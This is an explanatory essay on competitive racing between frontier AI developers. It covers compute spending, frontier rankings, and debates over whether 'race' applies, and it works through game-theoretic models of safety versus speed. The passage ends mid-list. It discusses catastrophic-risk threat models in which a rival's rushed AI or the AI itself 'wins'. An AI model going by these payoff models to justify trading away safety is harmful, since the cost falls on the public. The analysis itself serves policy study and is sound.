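# How Compute Spending, Research Direction and Closeness to the Frontier Affect Racing Between AI Developers

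## What does it mean to say that AI developers are racing?

Racing between AI developers is competition in which the companies that build the most capable AI models work faster, or take less care over safety, than they would if their rivals were making no progress. There are few such companies. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the industry, covers five of the largest: OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes the Claude models; Google DeepMind; Meta Superintelligence Labs; and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Commentators tend to cite three things as causes or proof of a race between them: how much they spend on computing, what kind of research they do, and how close their models are to the best in the world. Whether any of these causes or proves a race depends partly on what "racing" means, and writers on the subject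 disagree about that.

### Compute and the frontier

Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity that developers use to train, test and run AI models. A developer can use its chips to serve customers, do capability research or do safety research. Serving customers means running a finished model to answer their requests, which is called inference. Capability research makes models able to do more. Safety research aims to make them less likely to cause harm, for instance by testing them for dangerous abilities or studying their inner workings.

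Developers use capability research compute for experiments, for generating artificial training data and for training models that they never release, as well as for the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to those final runs.

Anthropic's filing for its stock market listing gives more recent figures. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* puts the company's compute bill for the first half of 2026 at $8.95 billion. Paying customers accounted for $2.38 billion of that and free users for at most an estimated $640 million, which leaves at least $5.9 billion for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. That last sum includes safety research, but the figures do not show how much. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single,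 shared resource across all workloads" and does not disclose how it decides the split, so it can move chips from customers to research without any purchase that an outsider would notice.

The frontier is the capability level of the most capable models that exist at a given time. In late 2026, which developer holds it depends on the week and the measure. On an index that the firm Artificial Analysis compiles from its own tests of models, the lead went from Anthropic to Google and back within three weeks. On 27 October, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57 and Google's best model with 50 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon then reached 60, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 passed it with 65, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*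 (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra moved into second place on 17 November.

Other measures rank the developers differently. *AI: Anthropic vs OpenAI, the Frontier Scoreboard* (2026), by the newsletter writer Michael Parekh, notes that the best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI tie at about 174 on Epoch AI's capability index. *AI 大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, gives the mid-November rankings on Arena, a site where users vote between answers without knowing which model wrote them. Google came first, Meta third and Anthropic fourth, while OpenAI had no model in the top ten and the best Chinese model came twentieth. All of these rankings cover only public models. According to Parekh, OpenAI has an unreleased model that beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the company's internal measure of how well a model predicts text. The true frontier is therefore probably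 some way ahead of the public one.

### What counts as racing

Under the definition at the top, a developer is racing if it would slow down or test its models for longer once its rivals stopped advancing. A developer that would carry on as before is just moving fast. Racing in this sense comes in degrees, and the term doesn't imply that the speed is wise or unwise.

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses a stricter definition. It defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as an AI that can act autonomously over long periods and matches the most competent humans in every cognitive field. An actor races to AGI if the goal of getting there faster than others primarily drives its decisions about AI development. This definition requires a goal state, so the paper accepts that there is no such thing as a GDP race, because nobody can reach the end of it. The counterfactual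 definition doesn't require an end point, so a company that skips a month of safety tests because a competitor's launch is due has raced, even if both companies will be launching models for decades.

Racing differs from ordinary competition on price and product. Artificial Analysis reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra at 20% below the price of its predecessor, which matched the price of Anthropic's top model. Without Anthropic, OpenAI might well have charged more, but a price cut is neither faster development nor weaker safety work, so it does not count as racing. Ordinary competition can lead to racing, though, because a company that is losing customers to a better model may hurry out a better one of its own instead of cutting its price or improving its service.

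Developers would do some work quickly even without rivals. A monopolist with more customers than its chips could serve would have good reason to build data centres. People who hope advanced AI will cure diseases and raise living standards also have a reason to want it early, regardless of who else is working on it.

An arms race differs from a race between developers because the competitors are states and the prize is military security. It affects developers mainly as a reason, or an excuse, for regulating them lightly. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that OpenAI has argued against some proposed AI rules, including rules on copyrighted training material, by saying they would hurt America's chances against China.

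### Drivers and signals

People who discuss racing often confuse its drivers with its signals. A driver is a fact that changes a developer's incentive to race, while a signal is a fact that helps an observer tell that the developer is racing. A fact can be one, both or neither.

Suppose that two labs each double their compute in the same year, the first because it has more paying customers than it can serve, and the second only because a rival announced a giant data centre. If their rivals stopped expanding, the first lab would still build and the second would cancel its order, so only the second is racing. An outside observer would see both labs buying the same chips and paying the same bills, and could not tell which one was racing. The first lab's order might also alarm a third company into speeding up, so a purchase that was not a sign of racing can still cause it.

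Real cases are harder to classify. Epoch AI says that Anthropic moved to secure more compute because demand for its models was growing rapidly, so Anthropic looks like the first lab. But customers choose between rival models, so that demand depends partly on keeping up with competitors. Anthropic also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware, and the chips it buys to serve customers can end up being used for research. An order therefore reflects what managers expected of customers and competitors at least a year before the chips were used.

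A developer may also use less compute for a training run because it is racing. OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks market pressure was the likely reason, because OpenAI had found a more productive way to use compute late in training but did not want to take the time to scale it up. The total compute behind GPT-5, including experiments, was probably still higher than GPT-4.5's.

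Research direction looks like a better signal, since a developer that shifts chips from safety research to capability research because a rival is gaining fits the definition closely. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, also focuses on how developers divide their resources in its proposal for pacing, which means deliberately limiting the speed of capability growth. Under the proposal, if automated AI research crosses a risk threshold, incentives should push developers to move resources from it into inference and new applications, or into making such research safer. However, outsiders rarely see how developers divide their resources. OpenAI promised 20% of its secured compute to a team working on the control of very advanced AI, but it disbanded the team in 2024. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note press reports that OpenAI never kept the promise.

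Closeness to the frontier is more plausible as a driver of racing than as a signal of it. A company may be near the top simply because it has good engineers, so an observer can infer little about its motives from its position. But leads have become short. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-4 led for roughly a year after March 2023, and the next-longest lead lasted a little over three months. Epoch AI also argues that small open models, which anyone can download, catch up so quickly that a company cannot hold a market advantage without changing its products, and must either keep improving its models or offer something else, such as better integration with other software. Of these two responses, only improving the models could amount to racing.

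### Is "race" the right word?

The best-known objection comes from Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In a 2023 essay for TIME, she described a classic arms race, in which two sides spend heavily on weapons, neither gains on the other, and neither dares to stop alone. One side could at least win that race, but she argued that the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing can be the losing move. She compared the situation to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where one person decides to sprint because he thinks he can do it more carefully than someone else would.

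In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Katja Grace (2026) distinguishes between many people building AI very fast and a situation in which going very fast is the best selfish move. She illustrates the difference with chess champions playing furiously at an event where all the prizes go to the winners at checkers. They are playing chess, but the event is not a chess tournament in the sense that matters, and their strategy is a mistake. She likens AI development to a set of cities, each hauling a wooden horse through its own gates before its enemies can get one, without knowing whether the horses hold treasure or soldiers. The distinction matters because developers use the word "race" to justify imposing large risks on other people and giving up on coordination with rivals whom they presume to be immovable. Both justifications require the incentives of a race, not just people hurrying.

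Grace's argument is consistent with the counterfactual definition, since she grants that developers are racing but disputes that it serves them. How far she is right depends on how much of the danger a developer bears itself. She conceded in TIME that researchers and investors chasing fame and fortune may care a good deal about which company wins, even when the rest of society does not, so speed might benefit them. The results of formal models of racing also depend on how much of the danger a developer bears.

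Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), go further in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, and deny that the race has a finish line. They also think a lead is worth less than it seems, because AI knowledge spreads to competitors. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024, and the Chinese lab DeepSeek had its own version four months later. Customers also switch models easily, so being first does not lock them in. They argue that talk of a race can also create one, because each side treats the other's investment as evidence that it must invest too. They worry most about the damage to safety, since a race rewards speed over caution.

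They argue against the idea that the United States and China are racing, and their essay is stronger on that than on companies. They expect "normal competitive pressures" between labs to continue whatever governments do, and they worry that talk of a race gives labs an excuse to neglect safety. Leakiness may even make companies hurry more, since a company whose lead lasts four months must constantly renew it. They see an argument for a durable lead only in the case of recursive self-improvement, where AI systems take over the work of building better AI systems. They doubt that it would produce one, because returns to research usually diminish and chips and electricity would become the bottleneck.

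Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also write mainly about states, but their reasoning applies to any two rivals. They start from the assumptions of people who favour racing: AGI is feasible soon, it would give its owner a decisive advantage, it matters greatly who that owner is, and somebody else is racing or soon will be. They first lower the payoff for both sides racing, to account for the catastrophic risks. They then question whether the winner would dominate, which lowers the payoff for racing while the other side doesn't. The numbers below are the payoffs to one side, and only their order matters.

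| Outcome for one side | Pro-racing view | After adding the risks | After doubting the prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only its rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two columns, racing is the better choice whatever the rival does, although both sides would prefer that neither raced. In the last column, a side gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back. But racing still never does worse than holding back, and it does better if the rival races, so even a small remaining prize for the winner would recreate the trap in the first two columns. The paper takes no position on what an actor should do if it is certain that its opponent will race regardless. Its argument depends on the claim that no actor is in that position, because holding back makes the opponent less likely to race.

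They also argued in 2025 that there was no race to AGI, citing low government investment, the free movement of staff between labs and countries, and the many frontier models that developers released openly. This evidence counts more against a race between states than against one between companies, because employees change jobs in any competitive industry. The evidence from open models is also weaker now, since the best one was 12 points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index in October 2026.

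Those who do see a race point first to the rewards for finishing first. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reports from the company's listing document that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", meaning recursive self-improvement, and that the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this. Companies have legal reasons to list every danger in such a document, so the claim may be overstated. In today's market, coming second is not much of a disadvantage. Parekh puts annualized revenue at $81 billion for Anthropic and about $70 billion for OpenAI, with each company worth around $1.2 trillion. The argument that only the first developer can win the prize therefore depends on self-improvement, the same exception that Arbel and Tokson consider and doubt.

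The other evidence is testimony from people in the industry. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic world depends on democratic countries developing AGI before authoritarian ones, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum classify most industry leaders as advocates of racing. David Kim recounts in *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both companies, left Anthropic in September 2026 before his stock options vested and wrote that the two were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Coxon's inside knowledge and the money he gave up by leaving lend him some credibility, but he describes speed and recklessness, which a lab without rivals could also show.

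Anthropic's position on the 2026 calls for pacing comes closer to showing what a developer would do if its rivals slowed down. According to Mowshowitz, the company will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. If Anthropic means this, it is racing by definition, because it would go slower if the others did. But a company that expects its rivals to refuse risks little by making such an offer.

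## Why would a developer give up safety to finish first?

Economists modelled races between companies long before AI developers began racing, usually with a patent as the prize. In Loury (1979), *Market Structure and Innovation*, several identical firms each spend money to hurry an invention, and the first to finish takes everything. A firm's chance of winning is its share of the total effort. If two firms try equally hard, each has a 50% chance. If one then doubles its effort, its chance rises to two thirds and the other's falls to one third. Each firm ignores the loss it causes its rivals, so all of them spend more than would be best for them as a group, and too many firms enter. Loury assumes that firms pay for their research up front, and finds that each spends less when it has more rivals. Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, assume that firms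 pay as they go until somebody wins, and find that each spends more when it has more rivals. Firms overspend in both models, but the only harm is wasted money, because neither model includes safety. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* points out that no firm can get ahead in these models, because past research doesn't affect a firm's current chance of winning.

### One race, one winner

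*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, added safety and unequal rivals to earlier models of races. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, c, which stands for its talent, money and other resources. Each chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. The winner's s is also the probability that its AI works as intended. If it doesn't, a disaster leaves every team with nothing.

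A successful AI is worth 1 to the team that builds it and 1 − e to each of the others, where e is called "enmity". At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A company could have a high e without disliking its rivals, for example because it would go bankrupt if one of them won.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and e is 0.5. If both chose complete safety, the leader would win, which would be worth 1 to the leader and 0.5 to the follower. But the follower could cut its safety to just under 0.8 and take the lead. It would then have a nearly 80% chance of an AI worth 1, which is better than a certain 0.5. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to stay in front.

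How far it cuts depends on when the follower stops finding it worthwhile to overtake. Call the lead Δ and the leader's safety s. To win, the follower has to go just below s − Δ, so overtaking is worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s, which is the probability that the leader's AI works multiplied by what that is worth to the follower. The follower is indifferent when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, or s = Δ/e.

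The leader chooses a safety level of Δ/e, where Δ is its lead, because the follower would overtake it at any higher level. If its lead is at least as large as e, it chooses complete safety. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety is 0.4 at e = 0.5, which gives a 60% chance of disaster, and 0.2 at e = 1, which gives an 80% chance. At e = 0.5, the follower sets its own safety at 0.2, which keeps it level with the leader, so the leader can't raise its safety without being overtaken.

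At e = 0.5, racing lowers the leader's expected payoff from 1 to 0.4 and the follower's from 0.5 to 0.2. Both would gain from an agreement to be completely safe, but the follower would be tempted to break it for the reason above. All of the danger comes from racing, because a team without rivals would win anyway and choose complete safety. The teams race even though a disaster would ruin them too, so making developers bear the consequences is not always enough to make them careful.

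Armstrong and colleagues find the average risk by drawing each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, µ. When µ is large, the gap between teams is usually bigger than the one point a team gains by dropping all precautions, so dropping them rarely changes who wins. When µ is small, risk-taking matters more than capability. The table gives the average chance of disaster from their formula when e = 1 and every team knows the others' capabilities.

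| Maximum capability (µ) | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 83% | 92% |
| 1 | 67% | 83% |
| 2 | 42% | 67% |
| 4 | 23% | 45% |

As µ approaches zero, the teams take no precautions at all. Extra teams make matters worse only because they narrow the expected gap between the top two, which averages µ/(n + 1) for n teams. A third team that is well behind the second changes nothing, so the number of developers matters less than how close the best two are. (The paper also finds that the risk is lowest when teams know nobody's capability, including their own.)

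The formula depends only on µ divided by e, so halving enmity (e) lowers the risk as much as doubling µ. Armstrong and colleagues think technology mostly determines µ, though they suggest favouring lines of research in which teams gain little by taking risks. They are more hopeful about reducing enmity, which teams can do by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging.

### Choosing safety again and again

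A real developer decides how careful to be repeatedly. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, model this as a race between two developers, each of which plays SAFE or UNSAFE in every round. A developer that always plays SAFE pays a cost each round, moves at speed 1 and needs W rounds to finish. One that always plays UNSAFE pays nothing and moves at speed s (here s stands for speed, not safety), which is greater than 1, so it needs only W/s rounds.

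Developers also split revenue in each round in proportion to their speed. Whoever finishes first takes a prize, B, and developers that tie share it. A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that is unsafe half the time runs half that risk.

Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers to see which behaviour spreads. The developers meet in pairs and tend to copy those who earn more, rather than working out the best strategy.

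In a short race, the prize is worth far more than the revenue, so this example leaves out revenue and the cost of safety, which are both small here. It uses values from the paper: the prize is 10,000, a safe developer needs 100 rounds to finish, and an unsafe developer is 1.5 times as fast but has a 60% chance of a setback that loses it the prize. Two safe developers would split the prize after 100 rounds, earning 50 each per round. An unsafe developer racing a safe one would finish in two thirds of the time and earn 150 per round, but it has only a 40% chance of keeping the prize, so its expected earnings are 60 per round. Two unsafe developers would earn 75 each per round, or 30 after accounting for the risk.

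| | Rival is safe | Rival is unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is safe | 50 | 0 |
| Developer is unsafe | 60 | 30 |

Being unsafe pays better whatever the rival does, yet two unsafe developers earn less than two safe ones.

This conflict exists only for some values of p_r. Two safe developers earn more than two unsafe ones if 1 is greater than (1 − p_r)s, which means that p_r is above 1 − 1/s. To see which behaviour spreads, Han and colleagues in effect compare how each does against a rival that is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe play comes out ahead only if p_r is above 1 − 1/(3s). In between, in what they call the dilemma zone, everyone would be better off safe but unsafe play spreads:

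1 − 1/s < p_r < 1 − 1/(3s).

If cutting corners makes a developer 50% faster (s = 1.5), the zone runs from a 0.33 to a 0.78 probability of losing everything. Corner-cutting therefore spreads even when developers face a three in four chance of losing everything. Above 0.78, safe development spreads without intervention. Below 0.33, two unsafe developers earn more than two safe ones, and Han and colleagues think regulation would do more harm than good.

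Safety is easier to sustain in the upper part of the zone than in the lower part. At p_r = 0.7, an unsafe developer earns 45 against a safe rival, less than the 50 it would get by being safe. Each developer would therefore stay safe if it were sure the other would, and a promise between them could hold without enforcement. At p_r = 0.6 it could not, because a developer would earn more by breaking it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), which turns the game into an experiment and uses different payoffs, finds that always being safe and always being unsafe are both equilibria when p_r is between about 0.52 and 0.92.

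More competitors widen the zone. With five developers and the same speed, the zone's upper end rises from 0.78 to 0.94, because a larger group is more likely to include at least one developer that cuts corners and wins.

The usual remedies for bad behaviour in repeated games do little in a short race. Han and colleagues include developers that play tit-for-tat, starting safe and then copying their rival's previous move. This strategy often sustains cooperation, but here it doesn't change the bounds. By the time the copier reacts, its rival is already ahead, and any lead is enough to take the whole prize. Catching unsafe developers doesn't help much either, because in the model they lose only that round's revenue. Fines that were small compared with the value of winning would also do little to deter them.

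### Longer races

When the race lasts a million rounds, the same prize is worth only 0.01 per round, so the revenue, which the paper sets at 4, matters far more. Safe developers take over unless the risk of a setback is low and detection is unlikely. Tit-for-tat and detection also start to work.

When risk is low, the dilemma can reverse, so that safe play spreads even though all developers would earn more if none of them played safe. Suppose that the chance of a setback is 0.1, the chance of detection in each round is 0.6, and safety costs 1. Two safe developers earn 1 each per round, and two unsafe ones earn about 1.15 each. But an unsafe developer facing a safe one earns only 0.86, because it often loses its revenue to its rival, which earns 2.04. Han and colleagues conclude that in such cases policymakers should encourage risk-taking, for instance by monitoring developers less.

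This conclusion is weak because "social welfare" here means the developers' average earnings. The unsafe pair in the example earn more mainly because they avoid the cost of safety, and harm to users and bystanders isn't counted. If each unsafe developer caused outsiders as little as 0.16 of harm per round, the pair's advantage would disappear. The lower bound of the dilemma zone in short races has the same weakness. The upper bound is more informative because it only describes which behaviour spreads among developers that care about their own earnings.

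Whether frontier AI is a short race or a long one depends on how large and how near developers think the final prize is. Anthropic's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve recursive self-improvement sounds like a short race. But it already earns so much that it would lose a lot in every round if customers stopped trusting its products. Han and colleagues acknowledge that talk about how close AGI is could affect the race. In their model it easily could, because developers that come to believe the finish is near have reason to behave as they would in a short race.

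### When some developers have more influence than others

In the models so far, every developer was equally likely to compete with every other. Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, instead placed developers in networks, where each one competes only with its neighbours and copies those that do well. This changed almost nothing on a grid where each developer had four neighbours. They also simulated networks of 1,000 developers in which most had a few links and a small number of hubs had very many. In short races on these networks, unsafe play became less common and the dilemma zone shrank, although it did not disappear. The improvement was larger when a developer's competitors also competed with each other, but there was no improvement at the low-risk end of the zone.

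The payoffs in the short race may explain why hubs help. A hub competes in many races at once, so its total earnings are high and its neighbours tend to copy it. An unsafe hub earns 60 per round from each safe neighbour at first, but only 30 once that neighbour copies it. A safe hub keeps earning 50 from each neighbour that copies it, so a successful safe hub tends to stay successful.

Cimpeanu and colleagues also made some developers permanently safe, starting with the best connected. In short races, making a few developers safe led many others to become safer. In long races, making only the best-connected developer safe, 0.1% of the population, was enough to make nearly everyone safe in most runs. The researchers consider it a drawback that this happened even at risk levels where developers would have earned more by being unsafe. Uneven networks also sometimes increased unsafe play in long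 races, even though safety would have been better for everyone.

This doesn't show that one careful frontier lab will make the others careful. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each developer's earnings by its number of links, most of the benefit disappeared, so it seems to come from the hubs' larger earnings and not from the shape of the network alone. The few leading AI companies also compete with each other directly, which looks more like the population without a network. In that population, making 10% of developers permanently safe had very little effect on the rest. A large developer might have more influence over smaller companies that build on its methods than over its closest rivals.

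### How much do the results depend on the assumptions?

Both models assume that the race has a finish line. In Armstrong's, a team chooses its level of safety once and never meets its rivals again, so no team can reward another for restraint or punish it for recklessness. If Arbel and Tokson are right that AI has no finish line, this setup exaggerates the pressure to give up safety. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) describes a game in which two firms choose their speed in every period, and both racing and pacing can be equilibria at intermediate levels of danger.

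Making the end of the race uncertain changes the game less than removing it. In the version of Han's game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), the race lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one. Nobody knows which round will be the last, but whoever is ahead at the end still takes the prize. Han and colleagues note that AGI may require solutions to several problems, each with its own race, and that the discovery of unsafe behaviour could lengthen a race. If it does, cutting corners would save a developer less time than Han and colleagues assume.

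Developers are also safer in the model when the prize is shared instead of going to a single winner. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to Armstrong's model, under which the winner donates part of any enormous profits to good causes. This makes losing less bad, which has the same effect as lowering e. The leader with a lead of 0.2 and an e of 1 had a safety of 0.2. If all teams pledge half the prize to causes they value as much as their own profits, its safety doubles to 0.4, and a pledge of 80% makes it completely safe. If they consider the donation 40% as bad as a disaster, pledging half raises safety only to 0.32. A market in which the runner-up also earns a lot should have a similar effect without any pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI have similar revenues today, so on this reasoning they have little reason to race for current customers,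 unless they expect the next prize to be harder to share.

In another respect, assuming a single winner makes Armstrong's model too optimistic. It counts only the winner's safety, as though everyone else stopped work once the first AI succeeded, but real developers release their AI systems even when they come second. In the example with e = 0.5, the leader's safety was 0.4 and the follower's was 0.2. If the follower also released its AI, the two risks were independent, and neither team changed its choices, the chance of avoiding disaster would drop from 40% to 8%.

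The models also assume that safety always slows development. In Armstrong's, each extra unit of safety lowers a team's score by one unit. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) states the assumption openly, saying that rivals cut alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, to a minimum if it slows the growth of capabilities. But safety may not always slow development. In *ai arms race*, a discussion of Armstrong's paper on the forum LessWrong, one commenter argues that teams will need to be safe in at least some ways for their AI to be effective in the real world. An AI that ignores its instructions is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, so developers will do that part of safety work without encouragement. But the models still apply to precautions that customers don't notice, such as delaying a release for another month of tests.

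Finally, a disaster ruins every team in Armstrong's model, but only the unsafe developer that caused it in Han's main model. Han and colleagues also tried a version in which a safe developer loses some or all of its earnings when its unsafe rival has a disaster. This didn't change the bounds of the dilemma zone in short races, because a safe developer that has lost the prize has almost no earnings to lose.

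In the model, one unsafe developer's disaster does not ruin another. If a disaster at either company ruined both, the earnings of two unsafe developers in the table would drop from 30 to 12, and the dilemma zone at s = 1.5 would run from about 0.18 to 0.71 instead of from 0.33 to 0.78. Safety would become worthwhile for the group at a much lower level of risk, but individual developers would be only slightly more willing to choose it.

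## When do shared risks make rivals slow down?

Armstrong's teams cut corners despite the shared risk of ruin, but they could not respond to each other. Real developers can watch their rivals and change speed at any time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh find that this can allow two firms that care only about profit to hold each other back if the danger is great enough.

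### Two firms and a safety threshold

Each firm has a capability, A, which grows at a speed the firm chooses, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold is the most capability the world can handle, given the state of safety research and institutions. The threshold rises at a fixed speed, g, between 0 and 1, which neither firm can change.

The more capable firm sets the frontier. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard, h, is the rate at which disasters happen, so a hazard of 0.01 per year means roughly a 1% chance each year. The hazard can rise with the frontier's distance above the threshold, but the argument is easiest to follow when the hazard is constant.

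The profit of firm i, whose rival is firm j, is

exp(αA_i − βA_j).

A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers it at rate β, which is smaller.

Suppose α is 0.10, β is 0.06, g is 0.5, and the firms discount future profits at a rate, r, of 0.05 a year. If both go at full speed, each firm's profit grows by 10% a year from its own progress and shrinks by 6% from its rival's, for net growth of 4%. If both pace, meaning they keep to the threshold speed, profits grow by 2% a year and there is no danger. When both go at full speed, they therefore gain 2 percentage points of growth but are exposed to the hazard.

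A profit that starts at 1 a year and grows at rate k is worth 1/(r − k) today. A hazard works like a higher discount rate, because a firm that may not exist next year should count next year's profit for less. Starting level on the threshold, each firm's payoff is

1/(r + h − (α − β)) if both race, and 1/(r − g(α − β)) if both pace.

Racing pays more if the first denominator is smaller, which happens when

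h < (1 − g)(α − β).

In the example, this cutoff is 0.5 × 0.04 = 0.02. The table gives the payoffs as multiples of a firm's current annual profit.

| Hazard per year | Both race | Both pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50 | 33 |
| 0.02 | 33 | 33 |
| 0.03 | 25 | 33 |
| 0.05 | 17 | 33 |

At a hazard of 0.01, the firms can't sustain pacing. Either firm can get at least 50 by going at full speed, whatever its rival does. If the rival is slower, the firm at full speed gets even more, and the danger is the same because that firm sets the frontier either way. Neither firm would want an agreement to pace, since both do better when they both race.

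Fudenberg and Koh use "racing" for going at full speed, whatever the reason. At a hazard of 0.01, a firm would choose full speed even if its rival had stopped, so by the counterfactual definition it isn't racing. Full speed is still dangerous, with about a 10% chance of a disaster within ten years. The firms count only their own lost profits, and they could sustain pacing at lower hazards if they also cared about everyone else's losses.

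### Why the same risk can lead to racing or pacing

A firm following the racing strategy always goes at full speed. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind goes at full speed until it catches up, while a firm that is ahead chooses whether and when to wait, knowing that its rival is catching up. If the two firms are level, they move with the threshold when they are on it, pause when they are slightly above it, and race when they are so far above it that waiting would not be worthwhile.

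Racing is an equilibrium, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from it alone, if the hazard is at most (1 − g)α. Pacing is an equilibrium if the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β). In the example, these cutoffs are 0.05 and 0.02, which gives three regions:

- Below 0.02, only racing is an equilibrium.
- From 0.02 to 0.05, both racing and pacing are.
- Above 0.05, only pacing is.

The cutoffs differ because slowing down alone costs more than slowing down together. A firm loses 5 percentage points of profit growth a year if it slows down alone, but only 2 if its rival slows down too. A hazard of 0.03 is therefore high enough to justify slowing down together, but not alone.

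Suppose the hazard is 0.03 and one firm is on the safety threshold, a year of full-speed work ahead of its rival. If the leader slows to the speed of the threshold, the rival catches up in two years. Slowing down is worth 31 times the leader's current annual profit if both firms then pace, but only 24 times if the rival keeps racing and the leader has to join in. Racing from the start is worth 25 times that profit. The leader should therefore slow down only if it expects its rival to do the same once they are level.

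When the hazard is above 0.05, a leader on the threshold gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because avoiding the danger is worth more than the lead it gives up. This depends on one firm being ahead, because if two firms are level and only one slows down, the other sets the frontier and the danger does not fall. A hazard of exactly 0.05 still belongs to the middle region, so two firms can end up racing even though racing makes each of them worth half as much as pacing would.

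Pacing is also harder to start late. At a hazard of 0.03, two level firms that are already above the threshold would pause only if they were less than about 3.2 years of full-speed work above it, and would otherwise do better by racing. At that distance, safety would need 6.4 years to catch up, and the firms would face the hazard throughout. A developer that believes safety is already far behind could use this as an argument for carrying on, but the argument would be good only from its shareholders' point of view.

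Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier, because firms that keep to the threshold give up less growth. If g were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the cutoffs would fall to 0.004 and 0.01, and the firms could sustain pacing at a hazard that led only to racing when g was 0.5. But if the hazard starts at zero and rises steadily with distance above the threshold, racing can remain an equilibrium no matter how close g gets to 1.

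Firms can also sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other departs from it. Up to the upper cutoff, this threat works whenever pacing together leaves the firms at least as well off as racing together. Each firm has to notice quickly that the other has sped up, so hidden progress makes pacing harder to sustain. Cooperation does not always lead to safe development. At a hazard of 0.03 in the example, the firms could earn more by taking turns at risky development than by pacing.

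### How fast would three labs go?

The example above used convenient numbers, so it can't show how much faster real developers go because of their rivals. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to estimate this for three labs during a "takeoff period", which begins with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the paper's model, each lab chooses a research share, the percentage of its compute that goes to capability research, and keeps it fixed for the whole period. Another 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

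At full speed, each lab's research share is 50%, takeoff lasts 18 months and the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. The last two figures are judgments rather than measurements, and come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In Gan's model, three racing labs complete takeoff in 18 months. A common rule that held every lab to the same research share, set at the level best for the labs as a group, would lengthen takeoff to 69 months.

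A lab has to cut research drastically to get that much delay. If x is the research share in percent, the length of takeoff in months, T, is given by

2^(T/12) = 1 + √(50/x) × (2^1.5 − 1).

At a research share of 50%, T is 18 months. Halving the share to 25% raises T to only 22.1 months, for two reasons. First, research has diminishing returns, so half the compute still produces about 71% of the progress. If compute were constant, this would stretch 18 months to about 25. Second, compute doubles every six months, so a slower lab has more compute by the time it reaches the later stages. Raising T to 69 months would require a research share of 0.06%, which means nearly stopping capability research for almost six years.

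### What a month of delay is worth

Delay gives safety researchers more time to learn, which makes every later stage of takeoff less dangerous, but it also means living with dangerous models for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in risk from one more month the "value of a month", and measures it as the drop in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard added up over takeoff. A 75% chance of catastrophe corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.39. When labs use half their compute for research, another month lowers this by 0.083, or 8.3% a month in Gan's units, which would bring the chance of catastrophe down to about 73%.

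The benefit of slowing down comes entirely from what people learn about safety in the meantime. If they learned nothing from safety research, delay would only add to the danger, and neither racing labs nor labs under a common rule would slow down.

A lab may refuse a month of delay that is worth this much for three reasons:

- It discounts the future, so finishing a month later costs it 0.25% of the value at stake.
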